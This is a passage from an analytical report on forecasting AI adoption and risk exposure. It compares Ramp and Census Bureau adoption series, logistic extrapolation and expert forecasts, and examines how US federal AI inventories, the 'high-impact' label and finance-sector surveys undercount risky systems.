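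Changes in Ramp's sample and method may also distort its growth rate. The number of businesses in the index rose from over 30,000 in 2025 to more than 85,000, and new customers may differ from old ones. In June 2026 Ramp changed its method to capture more spending by large companies on OpenAI and Anthropic, so figures from before and after the change may not be comparable. A forecaster can therefore use the index to check roughly how fast adoption has grown over a year, but not to spot a turning point within a few months.

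The two sectors with the highest AI adoption in Ramp's data, information (79.9%) and finance (73.7%), were also well above average in the Census survey in May, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* (2026). Large firms are ahead of small ones in both sources. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found a similar order of industries by scoring what companies wrote about AI in their annual reports. The industry averages had a correlation of 0.76 with answers to the old Census question.

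Lower in the ranking, the two sources can put sectors in opposite order. Manufacturers are above average on Ramp, at 60.9%, but were well below average in the Census survey in late 2025, at about 12%. Health care is below average on Ramp, at 42.5%, but was above the national Census rate in early October, at 27.6%. Ramp may attract unusually modern manufacturers, and many clinics may get their AI inside medical software that Ramp doesn't identify as an AI product. Neither explanation has been tested, so a forecaster ranking these two sectors shouldn't rely on either source alone.

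Geographic rankings agree only in part. Utah and Virginia are in the top five of both Microsoft's ranking of states and Anthropic's, which also covers the District of Columbia. California and New York are in Anthropic's top five, while Maryland, Texas and New Jersey complete Microsoft's. Some difference is natural, since Anthropic measures the amount of Claude use in 2025 and Microsoft measures the share of people using any major AI service in 2026.

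The sources may disagree more seriously about how countries compare. Microsoft ranks the United States 21st in the world for AI use, but in a survey that also covered six European countries, US workers reported using generative AI on the job more than workers in any of the six. Both can be true if none of the six is among the 20 economies ahead of the United States, or if Europeans use AI more outside work. A forecast about workplaces should give more weight to the survey, because Microsoft's rate doesn't separate work from private use.

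## How well reported adoption has predicted later adoption

The Census business survey asks firms whether they use AI and whether they expect to in the next six months, so later survey results show whether those expectations were right. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 paper by Highfill and Samuels of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), compares the expectations with the outcomes from 2023 to 2026. It is the most direct test so far of whether adoption disclosures predict later adoption.

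### Firms' predictions and what followed

The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* compared the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later. The predictions were too high at first, then briefly too low, and recently close to right. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to the trade publication TechInformed. The paper found that predictions came within two percentage points of actual use on average, and that accuracy varied greatly between industries.

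An error of two points is large for those years, when the rate itself seldom moved by much more than that in six months. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two straight lines to the answers to the old question. The rate rose by 1.2 points a year until late August 2024 and by 4.4 points a year after that, or 0.6 and 2.2 points per half-year. A forecast of no change would also have been within about two points most of the time.

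A forecast of AI adoption can be close on the level but far off on growth. Bonney and colleagues reported that 5.4% of firms used AI in February 2024, and that firms expected the rate to reach about 6.6% by the autumn. By September it was about 5.7%. The forecast missed by less than a percentage point, but firms had predicted about four times as much growth as occurred.

Firms' expectations predicted adoption better when growth picked up. Allen notes that around 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June was in line with this. Goldschlag argues that expectations gave early warning, because they began to climb in August 2024 while actual use stayed on its old trend until early 2025. Poleg fitted two straight lines to actual use and dated the change to late August 2024, which would mean there was no early warning. But he calls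 that date exploratory, and his method would give a date even if growth sped up gradually, so the data don't settle how long before actual use the expectations began to climb.

The recent close match is easier to check, because several published expectations have now come due:

| Expectation | Made in | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20% of firms (Highfill and Samuels) | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026 |
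| About 4 points above 17.3%, so about 21.3% (Goldschlag) | November 2025 | 20.6% in mid-May 2026 |
| 22% (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 21.1% on average, mid-May to late July 2026 |
| 23% at most (U.S. Census Bureau) | December 2025 to early May 2026 | 24.6% in early October 2026 |

The later readings in the second and third rows are from Kent Applied's list. On that list, the readings for April to June range from 19.5% to 21.7%, so the match in the first row looks closer with some surveys than with others. Still, these forecasts were clearly more accurate than assuming no change, which would have predicted a rate near 17.5%.

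The last row suggests that firms' expectations may no longer predict adoption as well as they did. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the share of firms expecting to use AI stayed between 20% and 23% from December to early May. Firms answering in early April were looking ahead to early October, when the share using AI was at least one percentage point higher than any of those expectations.

Firms in some industries had under-predicted their AI use before then. TechInformed reports that use in professional services and finance grew faster by the second quarter of 2026 than firms there had expected in late 2025. But some of the difference between industries is probably noise. Goldschlag's standard errors of one to three points for a sector apply to expected use as well as current use. If both errors were two points, a sector's expected use and its later reported use would typically differ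 by more than two points even if every firm had predicted its own use perfectly. Averaging several surveys, as the quarterly comparisons do, reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

The changed question also makes it impossible to check the predictions firms made in the summer of 2025 against later survey answers. Those firms were predicting their use of AI "in producing goods or services" in early 2026, but by then the Bureau had stopped asking about that.

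These comparisons check the survey against itself, so they test whether the answers are consistent, not whether they are true. A clinic that doesn't know its records software contains AI will report no use and expect none. Six months later it will report no use again, and its forecast will count as accurate. The comparisons also use national or industry totals, so a firm that planned to adopt and didn't can cancel out one that adopted without planning to. The match in 2026 is good evidence that a forecaster can use the expectations question to predict the next few Census readings, but it isn't evidence that 21% was the right level.

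Highfill and Samuels also tested whether early adopters got what they wanted from AI. In a 2019 Census survey, firms gave their reasons for adopting it between 2016 and 2018. The most common were to improve quality, upgrade outdated processes, automate tasks and expand what they sold. The researchers compared these reasons with later figures for each industry's output, inputs and productivity. Industries where expanding the range of products was a relatively strong motive later had faster productivity growth. Industries where the motive was automating labour used more capital, but labour's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. AI use was also associated with more intensive research and development, which the researchers think may be a sign of changes still to come.

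The paper describes the links between motive and outcome as murky and the data as too coarse to isolate AI's effects. A handful of industry averages can't show much about the very few firms that had adopted AI at the time. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about predicting job losses from surveys in which companies say they are adopting AI to save labour.

### Extrapolating the Census series

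Expectations only reach six months ahead. For anything longer, forecasters usually extend a curve, and the usual choice is the S-shaped logistic curve:

*p* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *p* is the share of firms using AI at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *k* is the speed, and *m* is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Rearranging gives

ln(*p* / (*K* − *p*)) = *k* × (*t* − *m*)

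With a ceiling of 100%, the left side is the log-odds of adoption, which rise by the same amount, *k*, every year. A forecaster can therefore draw a straight line through two readings and extend it. The log-odds are zero when half of all firms use AI.

Allen's figures imply that 5.7% of firms used AI in September 2024 and 9.6% in September 2025, both on the old question. In log-odds, that is a rise of 0.56 in a year, from −2.81 to −2.24. On the new question, the rate in December 2025 was about 18%, or −1.52 in log-odds. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have handled the change of question in three ways.

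A forecaster who ignores the change of question would draw one line from 5.7% to 18%. The log-odds of adoption then seem to rise by 1.03 a year, and the remaining 1.52 needed to reach 50% takes about a year and a half. If she starts from 18% but keeps the old pace of 0.56 a year, reaching 50% takes 2.7 years. If she disregards the new question and extends the old series from 9.6%, it takes 4.0 years.

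| Method | Half of firms use AI by | Forecast for early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Join the two series | Mid-2027 | 33% |
| Old pace from the new level | August 2028 | 26% |
| Old question only | September 2029 | 16% |
| Census reading | | 24.6% |

The forecast from the joined series was off by about nine points within ten months, while the forecast that kept the old pace from the new level was off by one point. The 16% estimate can't be checked, because no firm has answered the old question since the autumn of 2025, but it may well be a fair estimate of what firms would have said. An even more careless forecaster, using only the last two readings, would have predicted that half of all firms would be using AI by the middle of 2026.

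The middle method worked partly because it carried over the growth in log-odds. Under the old question, the rate had risen by 3.9 points in a year. Adding points at that pace to 18% would have given about 21% for October, more than three points too low. Growth in points tends to speed up while adoption is low, and the new question started from a higher level.

The accurate 2026 forecast doesn't show that the curve will hold in later years, because that forecast hardly depends on the ceiling, the share of firms that will ever use AI. For October 2026, the middle method gives 25.6% with a ceiling of 100%, 25.2% with a ceiling of 80% and 24.5% with a ceiling of 60%. All three are within about a point of the actual reading, so the 2026 data can't show which ceiling is right. The ceiling matters much more for later years. With a ceiling of 60%, the three methods predict that half of all firms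 will use AI after 2.2, 4.1 and 5.5 years, instead of 1.5, 2.7 and 4.0 years with a ceiling of 100%. A ceiling of 45% would fit the early readings just as well, but more than half of firms would then never use AI.

Estimates of the speed are also unstable. Six-survey averages, which include each panel once, give these results:

| Surveys, by end of two-week period | Average rate | Pace since previous row, in log-odds per year | Half of firms by, at that pace |
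|---|---|---|---|
| November 16 to January 25 | 17.9% | | |
| February 8 to April 19 | 18.9% | 0.30 | Early 2031 |
| May 3 to July 12 | 20.8% | 0.51 | Early 2029 |
| July 26 to October 4 | 23.3% | 0.64 | Mid-2028 |

A forecaster who kept updating the same model between April and October would have moved the date forward by two and a half years. Some of the acceleration in the last row may come from the new annual sample of firms, which began in late July. But growth also changed pace on the old question, where Poleg found that the yearly gain more than tripled in 2024 and Allen found a slowdown in the second quarter of 2025. Growth measured over a few months is therefore a poor basis for forecasting a date several years away.

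### Forecasts that depend on an adoption series

Some forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 rest directly on an adoption survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that collects monthly predictions from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. The exact question appears on *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a page on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. The answer will come from a future round of the St. Louis Fed's study, or "a similar study" chosen by a panel that the project's organisers appoint.

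That fallback is sensible because a survey may not exist in 2030, but it means a committee's choice could decide the answer. A study based on workers' own estimates of their hours and one based on software logs might differ by a factor of two, and the 2030 panel may have to pick between them after seeing both results. "Assisted" work may also become harder to measure. If AI is built into most office software by then, workers may not notice much of the help they get, and a survey of workers could undercount it.

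Even the starting point is uncertain. The organisers estimated that AI assisted with 2% of work hours in September 2024, but they have also used a baseline of about 4.1% for November 2024. The worker survey's estimate for early 2026 was 5.2%, and reaching the median forecast of 18% by 2030 would take growth of about 30% a year from there. That would be a sharp slowdown if growth is measured from the lower baseline, since AI's share of work hours has then roughly doubled each year, but a speed-up from the higher baseline, which gives growth of about a fifth a year.

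The experts' shorter forecasts have held up well so far. They expected 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027, and the figure of 5.2% in early 2026 is on course for that. They disagreed a lot about 2030, with a quarter of them expecting more than 30% and a tenth expecting more than 40%. The median member of the public expected 10%.

The Metaculus question about how many business leaders will call their deployment of AI "mature" in 2029 has bigger problems. The estimate of 75.4% comes from only three forecasters, and the result depends on what leaders mean by "mature". Leaders who call their deployment mature in 2026 because every employee has a chatbot may not do so in 2029 if their competitors run whole departments with agents, so the share could fall while adoption rises.

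The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) doesn't use AI surveys to set its timeline, so a reworded Census question can't affect its projection. It starts from a framework by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which the productivity gain depends on how much economic activity AI affects and how much it cuts costs there. It bases the speed of adoption on the historical spread of the commercial web and cloud computing. The projection therefore doesn't reflect how fast AI is actually spreading, and its accuracy depends on how closely AI adoption follows that of the earlier technologies.

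The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over three years, whereas employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. At most one of these employment forecasts can be right for the same firms. The obvious way to find out is to survey the executives again around 2029, but they would then be assessing their own predictions.

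The November 2025 change could have made a forecasting question resolve the wrong way, though there is no well-documented case. Suppose a question written that September had asked whether the Census rate would pass 15% by the end of the year. The old trend pointed to about 11%, so a good forecaster would have put the chance near zero. But the published rate was 17.3% by mid-November, so the question, read literally, would have resolved yes.

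Writers have made the same kind of mistake about past adoption. AI News reported that the Census survey put AI use at around 9% in early 2024, rising to 18% by December 2025. The 18% is the share of firms on the new question. The share of firms on the old question was about 5% in early 2024, so the 9% must be either the employment-weighted rate or a result from the longer set of questions the Bureau asked that winter. The comparison therefore mixes two questions and probably two ways of counting. The claim that adoption doubled happens to be about right, since the rate on the old question also doubled between early 2024 and September 2025.

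Leaving out the name of a data series can mislead forecasters as much as changing the survey question. The summary of the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026. That figure comes from Ramp's index, which covers only Ramp's customers, and the Census rate for all firms was under 25% at the time. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) cites both sources alongside McKinsey's latest survey, in which nearly nine in ten of 1,719 respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. More than a third of those respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. A question such as "Will half of businesses use AI by 2028?" has therefore already resolved as yes on the Ramp and McKinsey figures, but has roughly even odds on the Census figure.

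### Slow spread or slow measurement

In late 2025, Goldschlag interpreted the Census figures as a sign of slow diffusion. No sector expected a double-digit increase in six months, and he concluded that AI use among businesses would "keep chugging along". He compared it with older technologies. Electricity's share of manufacturing horsepower rose from 9% in 1909 to 53% in 1929. Unimate, the first industrial robot, entered use in 1961, and sixty years later 12% of US manufacturing establishments used robots.

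Others think the lag is in the measures. Ara Kharazian of Ramp argued that the Census Bureau had been undercounting AI use because its question left out back-office work, where he expects the effect on labour productivity to begin. The St. Louis Fed economists who compared American and European surveys attributed most of the differences in results to measurement. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, makes a related argument about productivity statistics rather than adoption rates. In his "J-curve", firms that adopt a major new technology first spend time and money reorganising, which is recorded as a cost, and the gains appear only later. He believes the gains have begun, after US productivity growth doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

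The two sides are partly talking about different things, and log-odds help to separate them. Computer use at work, Goldschlag's own example, rose by about 0.09 a year in log-odds between 1984 and 1997, and electricity in factories rose by about 0.12 a year. The Census rate for AI has risen at an annual pace of about 0.50 since November 2025. The worker survey's rate, which counts people as the computer figures do, rose by 0.42 in the year to November 2025. Starting from the Census rate of early October 2026, AI would reach half of firms around 2039 at the pace of computer use at work, or around the end of 2028 at its own pace over the previous eleven months.

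The slow-diffusion reading is therefore wrong about how quickly AI use of any kind has spread. It rested mainly on low adoption levels, which are the part of these surveys most sensitive to wording. It holds up much better as a claim about depth of use. Bick and colleagues report that at least 20% of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. The contrast is larger for individual job tasks. At least a fifth of the people who perform a task use AI for it in more than 40% of tasks, but at least half do so in fewer than 3%. The historical figure for electricity also measured depth, since it was the share of horsepower that was electric rather than the share of factories with any electricity. Its nearest equivalent for AI is the share of work hours spent using AI, which is 5.2%.

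Adoption data make it harder to support the claim that AI has already raised productivity. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity over three years. Workers report that AI saves them 2.3% of all work hours, but those savings built up over several years and may not have turned into extra output. US productivity usually grows by one or two percent a year, so AI could explain a doubling of that rate in 2025 only if most of the savings came in that one year and firms put nearly all of them to use. AI may have contributed, but other causes probably explain most of the increase.

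*AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, shows that the choice of measure can affect whether AI use appears related to growth. The paper finds that output has grown more strongly since 2020 in the combinations of state and industry where more workers say they use AI. The pattern does not appear when the paper uses the Census survey's rates by industry instead. The paper stresses that these findings are descriptive, not evidence of cause. The Census figures were also less detailed, since they varied only by industry. And the observations run from the second quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, spanning the change of question, which raised some sectors' rates far more than others.

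InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes a survey of experts in which differing beliefs about how fast AI will develop were not the main source of disagreement about long-run economic outcomes. Much of the disagreement remains among people who expect the same technology, which makes good data on how firms use it more valuable.

### Forecasting a series that may change

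A forecast should name the exact series it predicts, including the wording of the question and whether the survey counts firms or employees. "AI adoption in 2027" is too vague to check, but a forecast can be checked if it predicts "the national share of firms answering yes to the Census Bureau's core question on AI use, in the last reading before the end of October 2027". The forecast should also state what happens if the wording changes. Voiding the forecast is the safest rule, but it discards long-range forecasts, which are the most likely to be affected by a change. Using the last reading under the old wording keeps those forecasts but shortens their horizon.

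Breaks belong in the model as well as in the small print. In log-odds, this takes one extra term:

log-odds = *a* + *k* × *t* + *b* × *D* + noise

*D* is 0 before November 17, 2025 and 1 afterwards, so *b* measures the jump caused by the new question and *k* the underlying growth. If growth continued at the old pace through the government shutdown, *b* is about 0.58, which means the new wording raised the odds of a yes by about 80%. Each sector needs its own *b*. On charts, the equivalent is to leave a gap between the two wordings. In *Firms using AI*, Poleg plots them as separate series and warns readers not to treat the jump as growth.

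Ramp's January report mentions a Census economist who opposed the new wording because it meant giving up the trend from 2023 to 2025. The loss is smaller than the economist feared, because the old series is still useful for estimating growth, though not the level of adoption. Applying its pace of growth to the new level predicted October 2026 adoption to within about a percentage point.

Forecast intervals should be wide. Over 2026 the pace of adoption ranged from 0.30 to 0.64 in log-odds per year. Starting from 24.6% in early October 2026, those paces lead to 31% and 38% a year later, and the average pace since November 2025 leads to 35%. That range covers only uncertainty about the pace. The Bureau also reworded its question twice in eleven months, and the first change moved the rate by more than six points. Another change of that size would put the reading outside the range, most likely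 above it if the Bureau broadened the question again, so a year-ahead forecast that ignores this possibility is too confident.

Forecasters can guard against a fault in any one source by comparing growth across several. Growth is more comparable than levels, and an average of Ramp's 56% and the Census Bureau's 25% would not describe any group of firms. If growth changes pace in the Census survey, the worker survey and payment records at about the same time, a reworded question is unlikely to be the cause. In the summer of 2026, growth in the Census adoption rate sped up while Ramp's rate barely moved, which gave forecasters a reason to wait for the worker survey before concluding that adoption had accelerated.

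## What disclosures show about exposure to AI risk

A forecaster who predicts the number of AI systems correctly still knows little about how much harm they could do. Risk exposure is the harm to expect from a set of systems over some period, such as a year:

exposure = number of systems × people or assets each one affects × chance that it fails × harm to each when it does

Where systems differ, the forecaster has to do this calculation for each one and add up the results. Suppose one agency lists 50 tools that each sort email for 20 staff, and each tool has a 5% chance a year of a fault that costs each of its users $10. The agency's exposure is $500 a year. Another agency lists only one tool, which scores 200,000 benefit claims and has a 1% chance a year of a fault that costs each claimant $500. Its exposure is $1 million a year, 2,000 times that of the agency with 50 tools.

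Real entries differ as widely, though retiring any one of them shortens the list of active uses by one. By July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security had retired a tool for writing source code that had never left pre-deployment. It had also retired the Hurricane Score, which immigration officers had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond while their cases were pending, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

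Federal inventories supply only the first term of the formula. OMB's 2025 form has no field for how many people a system affects, how many decisions it informs or how often it has failed. Agencies do state whether a system uses personal data and, for deployed high-impact uses, describe its potential impacts in their own words. A forecaster can sometimes get the second term from other sources. If a tool screens every applicant to a benefits programme, for example, the programme's statistics give the number of people affected, but few outsiders can estimate the chance of failure.

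### Incident rates need a reliable count

The usual way to estimate a failure rate is to divide the number of known incidents by the number of systems in operation, so an error in the count of systems becomes an error in the rate. Suppose a government runs 300 systems but lists only 100, and journalists and auditors find 12 serious failures among all 300 in a year. Dividing by the 100 listed systems gives a failure rate of 12%, but the true rate is 4%.

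The size of the error depends on what the forecaster multiplies the published 12% failure rate by. If she expects the government to run 600 systems in two years and multiplies by that number, she predicts 72 failures instead of 24. If she multiplies by the expected length of the list, 200 entries, she gets 24, because the undercount that inflates the failure rate also shortens the list, and the two errors cancel. This works only if the reporting rate stays constant. If the government lists all 600 systems by then and 24 of them fail, the published rate drops from 12% to 4%, and the systems will look three times safer even though they haven't improved.

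Incidents can also go unreported. If nobody notices failures in systems that are not on the list, the forecaster sees about four failures among 100 systems. She then gets the failure rate right, at 4%, but counts only a third of the failures.

Counting systems that aren't running makes the failure rate look too low. Only 1,040 of the 3,611 entries in the 2025 federal inventory are marked as deployed, so dividing incidents by the whole list would understate the rate by a factor of about 3.5. The error would be smaller if many of the entries with no stage listed are also in operation.

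### What the high-impact label measures

The label for risky uses is the closest thing to a measure of harm in the federal inventories. In 2024, agencies marked 351 uses (16.5% of the list) as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". In 2025, they marked 445 (12.3%) as "high-impact", the category that replaced those two. The number of uses marked as risky rose by 27%, while their share of the list fell by a quarter.

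NASA accounts for more than a third of the fall in the share because it added hundreds of research entries and has only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be 13.9%.

The definition also changed, but less than some accounts suggest. The Security Industry Association's *What Security Companies Need to Know About the New OMB Guidance* (2024) shows that OMB's 2024 definition already used the phrase "principal basis". *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), which compares the two sets of rules, finds that the phrase was central to both. Brookings instead describes a move from AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes to AI that is "the principal basis" for them. The earlier phrase came from a separate list of purposes, such as policing, for which OMB presumed AI to be risky.

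The 2025 OMB memorandum uses "a principal basis" in both its definition of high-impact AI and its list of presumed uses. In 2024, software that ranks threat tips for analysts, who then read them all, would have been presumed risky if it significantly influenced which tips they pursued, and the agency would have had to argue that it wasn't risky. Under the 2025 wording, an official can say that the software was never a principal basis for anything, so the presumption does not apply. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact category without being high-impact itself.

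Agencies often used this argument. In the 2025 inventory, 110 entries have a new status for uses that fall in a presumed high-impact category but that the agency judged not to be high-impact. Adding them to the 445 gives 15.4% of the list, close to the 2024 share. This suggests most of the decline came from NASA's new entries and from how officials classified borderline uses, rather than from a shift towards safer AI.

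The effect of reclassification is clearer in the uses that Brookings could match between the two years. Of the 207 matched uses that had a risk label in 2024, 175 still had one and 32 lost it. Nine of those 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including machine learning that helps FBI field offices sort threats. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the label, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

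| Uses with a risk label | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched between the two lists | 207 | 183 |
| Not matched | 144 | 262 |
| All | 351 | 445 |

Among the uses that outsiders can match between the two years, the number with a risk label fell by 12%. All of the growth came from entries that can't be matched, which could be new systems, old systems under new names or old systems that agencies had failed to list. A forecaster therefore can't treat the 27% rise as growth in risky AI.

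### Why agencies drop the label

Labeling an AI system high-impact creates work for an agency, which must test the system before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and give affected people a way to appeal. OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to document these practices or stop using the system. An official can avoid most of this work by deciding that the system is not high-impact or is only a pilot.

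Some agencies changed the label or status of their high-impact AI uses as the risk management deadline arrived. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Energy Department removed the high-impact label from both of its deployed high-impact uses, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records management system. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses from deployed to pre-deployment or retired.

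Not all of these changes hid a risk. The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory. The earlier label was probably too broad, since it put an office assistant in the same category as software that reads breast scans. OMB also intended agencies to retire systems that can't meet the rules, and doing so reduces real exposure.

The changes at Homeland Security are harder to explain. Its border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its published risk information. Its immigration agency moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to "pilot" and deleted its risk fields, although the tool had been operational since September 2025 according to the department's own records. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the department publishes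 less about a system as soon as it lowers its view of the risk. The department did not respond to FedScoop before publication. In the same update, the department gave a reason for downgrading a visa database, which it described as a search tool, and raised an airport screening tool to high-impact.

NASA gives the most detailed defence of its low count of high-impact AI uses. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that strict safety standards for human spaceflight keep most of its AI in research, and that three uses it first thought might be high-impact were assessed and did not meet the criteria. This explanation is plausible for a space agency, but it would be less convincing from the Department of Health and Human Services, which also reports very few high-impact uses although its mission is public health.

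Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called the "principal basis" test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She said that most risky systems inform a person, and that it can be very hard to tell whether the AI or the person is the principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

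Hiring shows how much discretion agencies have in applying the test. In the August 2026 memorandum *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), who directs the government's personnel office, accepts that résumé screening falls in a category presumed to be high-impact. But he argues that it typically isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the applicant's documents and bases the decision on them. He takes a similar view of AI that scores or ranks candidates. Under the memorandum, the use is high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's output without checking the record, but an outsider can't see how carefully an official reads a file. Two agencies could use the same software in the same way and label it differently, much as New York City employers decide for themselves whether the city's hiring law covers their tools.

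Kupor also urges agencies to use more AI in hiring. The 2026 inventory could therefore contain more hiring tools but fewer labeled high-impact. A forecaster who relied on the label would then conclude that fewer applicants were exposed.

### Missing information about safeguards

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That figure probably predates VA's April update, since VA has most of the government's high-impact uses and told FedScoop that it had complied. FedScoop found that VA had filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. The share with gaps must have fallen since Brookings's count, though Homeland Security did not fill in most of its fields until July. But Friedler thought VA had described its precautions in more detail in 2024.

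An agency may have run a test even if it left the field blank, and a safeguard may not work even if the agency completed the field for it. NASA filled in the fields for its one high-impact use, but reported that monitoring was still in development and that nobody had finished an independent review. Most of the questions are multiple choice, so even a full set of answers doesn't show how often a system makes mistakes. The fields are better evidence of whether an agency manages its systems carefully than of how likely those systems are to fail.

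The forms can also contradict each other. The Energy Department reported a waiver from independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but labelled the tool as not high-impact, in which case it would not have needed a waiver.

### Whether the missing systems are the dangerous ones

If agencies left systems out at random, a forecaster could estimate total exposure by scaling up the known exposure, for example by doubling it if agencies reported half of their systems. But if agencies leave out dangerous systems more or less often than harmless ones, this estimate will be wrong.

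Suppose a government has 900 routine systems, each with an expected harm of 10 units a year, and 100 dangerous ones, each with an expected harm of 1,000. The total is 109,000 units. The share of it that an inventory captures depends mostly on the dangerous systems:

| What the inventory lists | Share of systems | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of routine systems, 40% of dangerous ones | 76% | 43% |
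| 40% of routine systems, 80% of dangerous ones | 44% | 77% |

The longer list would be the worse guide to risk.

The inventories omit some of the most dangerous uses of AI because the rules exempt the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with the data company Palantir, in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. No agency has to list a use like that. The intelligence agencies are also exempt from the risk practices, but Defense has to follow them and publish a summary of each waiver it grants. Those summaries could become one of the few public traces of its riskiest systems.

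The exemption for national security systems extends beyond the military. OMB's summary of comments on its draft rules (2024) records warnings that agencies could exempt systems with only a trivial national security purpose, and so shield AI used in policing and immigration. The final rules, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also limited public notice where it would reveal sensitive law enforcement information. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, said this exception might undermine the rules because police use of AI strongly affects people's rights.

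Agencies also left out systems in these areas that they were required to list. Auditors found that the tax service's criminal investigators had left contractors' case-building tools off its inventory, and California's prisons at first reported none of their scoring systems. Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory listed a translation tool used in immigration interviews as pre-deployment, although it had been live since June 2025, so a count of high-impact systems in operation based on that inventory would have missed it.

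Officials find it hardest to notice AI that someone else built, such as a contractor. Brookings found that contractors had a part in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave details, compared with about half of those not yet deployed, so most of the AI already affecting people is of this kind.

There is a serious case that agencies' AI inventories do show exposure to risk. Agencies can report common office uses collectively, but they must list every high-impact use individually. Facial recognition for police work must have its own entry even if the agency decides that it isn't high-impact, because it is not one of the 20 common uses. The rules are thus designed to reduce the number of routine entries while keeping the risky ones. The lists partly support this. Law enforcement accounts for 170 of the Justice Department's entries and 86 of Homeland Security's. The Homeland Security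 entries include Mobile Fortify, a much-criticised app that identifies people from photographs taken by agents, which few agencies would list if they were free to omit embarrassing uses.

Most of the systems missing from civilian lists are probably routine, such as AI features inside office software, but a few missing systems in policing, tax enforcement or immigration could matter more than hundreds of those. For the military and intelligence agencies, the disclosure rules make the gap widest where harm could be greatest. For civilian agencies, the evidence on this is a handful of cases, and nobody has measured the reporting rate separately for high-impact and routine uses. Until an auditor does, a forecaster should treat exposure estimated from the inventories as a minimum and should not scale it up by a single reporting rate for all systems.

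### Gaps in data on AI in finance

Financial regulators face the same problem with banks and insurers, and they have thought more about the other terms of the formula. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that a large majority collect data on AI adoption, mostly through voluntary surveys, but define AI in different ways. Fewer than half collect the data every year, and none collects it more often.

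The authorities know much less about how critical the AI is. A bank's AI service is critical if its failure could threaten the bank's survival, its essential operations or its ability to meet legal obligations. Judging this takes detailed knowledge of how the bank works, which a short questionnaire can't provide, so the few authorities that ask mostly rely on the firms' own ratings. Firms are inconsistent even about simple categories. Some that buy a model and then modify it report it as a third party's, while others report it as their own.

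Dependence on a few suppliers makes failures more likely to happen together. Suppose 100 banks each use an AI service that has a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given year. On average, one bank a year has an outage, whether or not the banks share a supplier. If each bank has its own independent supplier, the chance that ten or more have an outage in the same year is less than one in ten million. If they all share one supplier, there is a 1% chance that all 100 do. The exposure formula gives the same average in both cases, so a forecaster worried about a financial crisis also needs to know which supplier each bank uses.

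The best public figures on suppliers come from surveys by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which the Financial Stability Board summarises. Third parties implemented 33% of AI use cases in British finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers made up 44% of all those that firms named, up from 18%. The top three cloud providers made up about three quarters of those named.

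The 44% is a share of mentions, so a bank that runs its payments on a model counts the same as one that tries the model for drafting emails. Firms rated only about 16% of their third-party use cases as highly material. Combined with the 33%, this means about 5% of all use cases were both third-party and highly material in the firms' own judgement. This suggests much less dependence than the headline figure does, but the data are two years old, and three of those use cases at the largest banks could matter more than all the rest.

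The board proposes indicators for most parts of the exposure formula, some of which supervisors could collect through existing reports:

| What a forecaster needs | In US federal inventories | Proposed for finance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Entries, by stage | Inventories by activity, type of AI and materiality |
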